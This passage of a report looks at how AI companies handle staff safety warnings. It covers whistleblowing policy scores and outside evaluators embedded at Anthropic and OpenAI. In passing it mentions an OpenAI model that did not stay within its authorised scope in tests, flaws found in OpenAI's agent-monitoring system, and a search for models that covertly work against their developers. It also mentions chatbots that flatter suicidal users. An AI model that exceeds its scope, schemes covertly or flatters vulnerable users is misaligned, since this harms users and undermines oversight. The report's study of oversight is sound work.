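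| OpenAI: ChatGPT's adult mode | January 2026 | By March 2026 | March 2026: postponed the launch | 2 months | Up to 2 months | Yes, but the feature never reached users |

In the three cases where a warning probably or clearly matched a later public failure, the company acted only after the failure became public. Meta had known of its staff's objections for 13 months when the Wall Street Journal published its tests, and Meta deleted the rules four months later. OpenAI did not change its rule on police referrals for eight months, then revised it within 16 days of the shooting in Tumbler Ridge.

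Publicity may not have caused these changes, because it often comes with better evidence. After GPT-4o's release, OpenAI could see how a huge number of users reacted to it, which a handful of testers could not have shown. After the shooting, OpenAI knew that the user it had decided not to report had killed eight people. Meta has less of an excuse, because Reuters was asking about a document that Meta itself had written and approved. The company learned nothing new about its rules, so the prospect of an embarrassing article is the most likely reason for the deletion.

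xAI made both changes in response to an outcry over Grok's answers, since Kim's alleged warnings became public only in June 2026, months later. The two xAI rows therefore don't show that the company ignored a correct prediction. OpenAI may have postponed adult mode in response to its advisers and staff, but their objections reached the press at about the same time, and the company also had technical and business reasons to wait.

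OpenAI's exit agreements fit the same pattern. They became news in May 2024, and Altman said the company removed the clauses that month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

### Warnings that companies acted on

The table can't show how often companies ignore warnings, because most of its cases became known through a failure or a dispute. If a company acts on a warning in time, users see nothing unusual and have no reason to sue or call a reporter. The company also has little reason to announce that it nearly released something dangerous.

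Some of these cases do become public. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The news came out through a newspaper and did not identify any employee who had argued for the decision. The test results alone may have persuaded everybody. Google's caution about releasing a chatbot before ChatGPT appeared may be another example, though it is unclear how much staff warnings contributed to it.

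OpenAI has published an unusually complete record for gpt-oss, models whose weights anyone can download. Because users can retrain these models, OpenAI first retrained gpt-oss itself to be as dangerous as possible and measured what it could then do. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company asked outside assessors to review its methods over several weeks, and their comments changed the final procedure. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others, a public answer that few internal critics get.

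The missing cases can distort the picture a great deal. Suppose companies act on four warnings for every one they overrule. The odds that a company overrules a warning are then 1 to 4, which is 20 per cent. If overruled warnings are 20 times as likely to become public, the odds among publicly known warnings are

20 × 1/4 = 5

or 5 to 1, so companies would appear to overrule 83 per cent of warnings. The real numbers are unknown, and companies may well overrule far more than one in five.

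False alarms are also missing from the public record. If launch reviewers overrule a tester who predicted a disaster and nothing goes wrong, newspapers have no story. The record therefore probably exaggerates both how often companies ignore warnings and how often the critics are right.

### Company policies on raising concerns

Policies on raising concerns are meant to get warnings to the right people without publicity. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of six leading AI companies that had published its policy, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, the appeal that launched AIWI's campaign. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reported that one company, which AIWI has not named, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic had published a policy by February 2026.

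Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) contains the most recent grading, based on evidence up to 3 June. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, based mainly on international standards and the European whistleblower directive. The table shows five companies' overall scores and their points on three items that matter to a chatbot critic.

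| Company | Full policy public? | Anonymous two-way contact | Separate channel for reports about executives | Protection for going to the press in some cases | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5.7 |
| Google | No | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Meta | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The differences between the top three mean very little. The overall score appears to be the average of five group averages, and the group on reporting channels has eight items. If OpenAI earned the ten points it lacks for two-way anonymous contact, its score would rise by

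10 ÷ 8 ÷ 5 = 0.25

and it would draw roughly level with Google and Anthropic. A zero can also mean simply that the institute found no information.

Two-way contact lets investigators ask follow-up questions of someone who reports a problem anonymously. If a tester reports that a chatbot recommends fatal doses of a drug, the investigator will want to know which version she used and what she typed. Without a way to ask her, the investigator may have to drop the case or try to guess who sent the report.

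Anthropic's policy gets full marks for protecting reports of broken safety commitments and of attempts to deceive regulators or outside evaluators. But its title refers to noncompliance with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which mainly concerns catastrophic risks, so an employee worried that Claude flatters users may need another way to report it. The policy also lacks a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, who are most likely to overrule a warning about a launch.

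OpenAI's policy covers a wider range of misconduct, and an outside provider runs its reporting line. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. The policy scores only 2 out of 10 for protecting people who report that the company misled regulators or the public about risk, or suppressed safety results.

Google's employees can raise concerns through the channels in its Code of Conduct, which promises no retaliation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, to publish a full whistleblowing policy, but the laboratory still had not done so a year later. Google's high marks therefore depend partly on its own answers to a survey.

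Meta has a public harassment policy and an integrity line, but its whistleblower policy is available only to the people it covers. The company was also writing a procedure for reporting AI risks that would let employees raise catastrophic dangers anonymously. The institute found no explicit statement that Meta's non-disparagement agreements leave staff free to report safety problems. It also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which made the company's conduct look worse than its policy.

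xAI has said that its employees may raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies. It gave the institute some further details in an earlier survey but scored zero on every item specific to AI safety. This low score owes nothing to Kim's lawsuit, which he filed six days after the institute stopped collecting evidence. OpenAI's grade likewise predates the firings of Balesni, Korbak and Wang.

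Some companies said that their investigators could examine senior management and hire outside experts without anyone's approval, according to survey answers collected in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Those powers would be valuable if used, but the answers don't show that they ever have been.

Nobody appears to have independently checked whether these systems work. All five companies scored zero for outside certification and for measuring results, such as how quickly they resolve reports or how often people who make reports suffer retaliation. They also scored zero for monitoring how an employee is treated in the year after an investigation ends, when subtler retaliation might begin.

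Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics, so AI companies could do the same without revealing technical secrets. The number of reports alone would not be enough, because a low figure may mean that staff have few worries or that they don't trust the system. The institute suggests an anonymous staff survey, with a target of at least 70 per cent agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. An auditor could also check who read a sample of old reports and what changed.

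### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may share information with them much as they would with a colleague, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The company compared the arrangement to the way regulators place examiners inside the largest banks.

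Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised independent evaluators in September. Anthropic says that they need expertise, independence, enough access and the freedom to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that METR's team must not share what it learns with colleagues elsewhere in METR, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

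METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Withholding customer data protects users' privacy, but it could also keep METR from reading the conversations that best show how Claude affects people in a crisis. Withholding the architecture excludes the kind of information that worried Balesni and Korbak. Anthropic says that model designs are especially likely to leak, but that it will generally try to share them after an internal review when there is a strong enough reason.

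Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but it needs the company's approval to publish. If xAI had employed a reviewer like SecureBio in 2025, the reviewer could have tested Kim's warning about anthrax, though the public might not have seen the result.

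The right to comment on redactions helps readers only up to a point. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR stated in a report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research that some of the findings most important to its conclusions about risk had been redacted. Readers know that something important is missing but can't judge it. Earlier in 2026, METR acknowledged in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had relied on non-public evidence and had not examined whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of its own report.

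### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI first tried a more restrictive arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and their company-issued devices stayed in the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not disclose the redacted material on their own.

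The summary appeared on 22 October, 72 days after the work ended. The pilot helped OpenAI find flaws, and the company told the evaluators that it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards. The evaluators had not checked the fixes, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the problems were solved.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It promised them "deep access" and said they might uncover failures it had not anticipated, ITPro reported. Altman had pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, points out that the November terms fall well short of that pledge, because the projects are short, the evaluators have no access to Slack, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to.

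Apollo has the longest stated engagement, with six people working for four months. It will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers and publish two reports. OpenAI cannot demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable, but Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce initially has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and it cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.

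Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluation team. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer, but the objection is reasonable. A company needs to keep out people who might steal its designs, but it can use the same approval power to keep out people who might ask awkward questions. One remedy would be to let the company reject someone only for a stated security reason that a third party could review.

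### Could evaluators replace whistleblowers?

Outside evaluators have some advantages over a worried employee. They can run their own experiments, they don't lose their jobs if a manager dislikes the result, and a report by six specialists is harder to dismiss than one tester's hunch. If METR finds a fault at Anthropic, it can publish the finding, apart from the redacted parts, without breaking a confidentiality agreement.

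But they mostly examine only what the company has agreed to let them. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The projects also focus mainly on AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. A chatbot that flatters a suicidal user or flirts with a child may be doing what its training rewarded, so an evaluator looking for such systems might never examine it.

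Evaluators can also run out of time. When METR and Redwood examined the attack on Hugging Face, they had six days on site in total and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. An employee who saw the decisive message when a colleague sent it can point to it without searching through the records.

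The rule on interviews shows most clearly why whistleblowers are still necessary. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ordered her team aloud to skip a safety test, and OpenAI refuses to confirm it. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the accusation. The engineer could still take the accusation to a regulator.

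*Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited any company or provided meaningful oversight. METR now has much deeper access, at least at Anthropic, but Anthropic chose METR and can choose someone else next time. A regulator with a legal right of entry, like a bank examiner, would not depend on the company's goodwill.

Evaluators will probably do better work if employees help them. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that companies allow private interviews with their staff. Korbak has asked companies for clear rules on how employees may deal with outside auditors, Hindustan Times reported. With such rules, an employee could tell an evaluator about a frightening transcript without guessing whether her employer would later call the conversation a leak.
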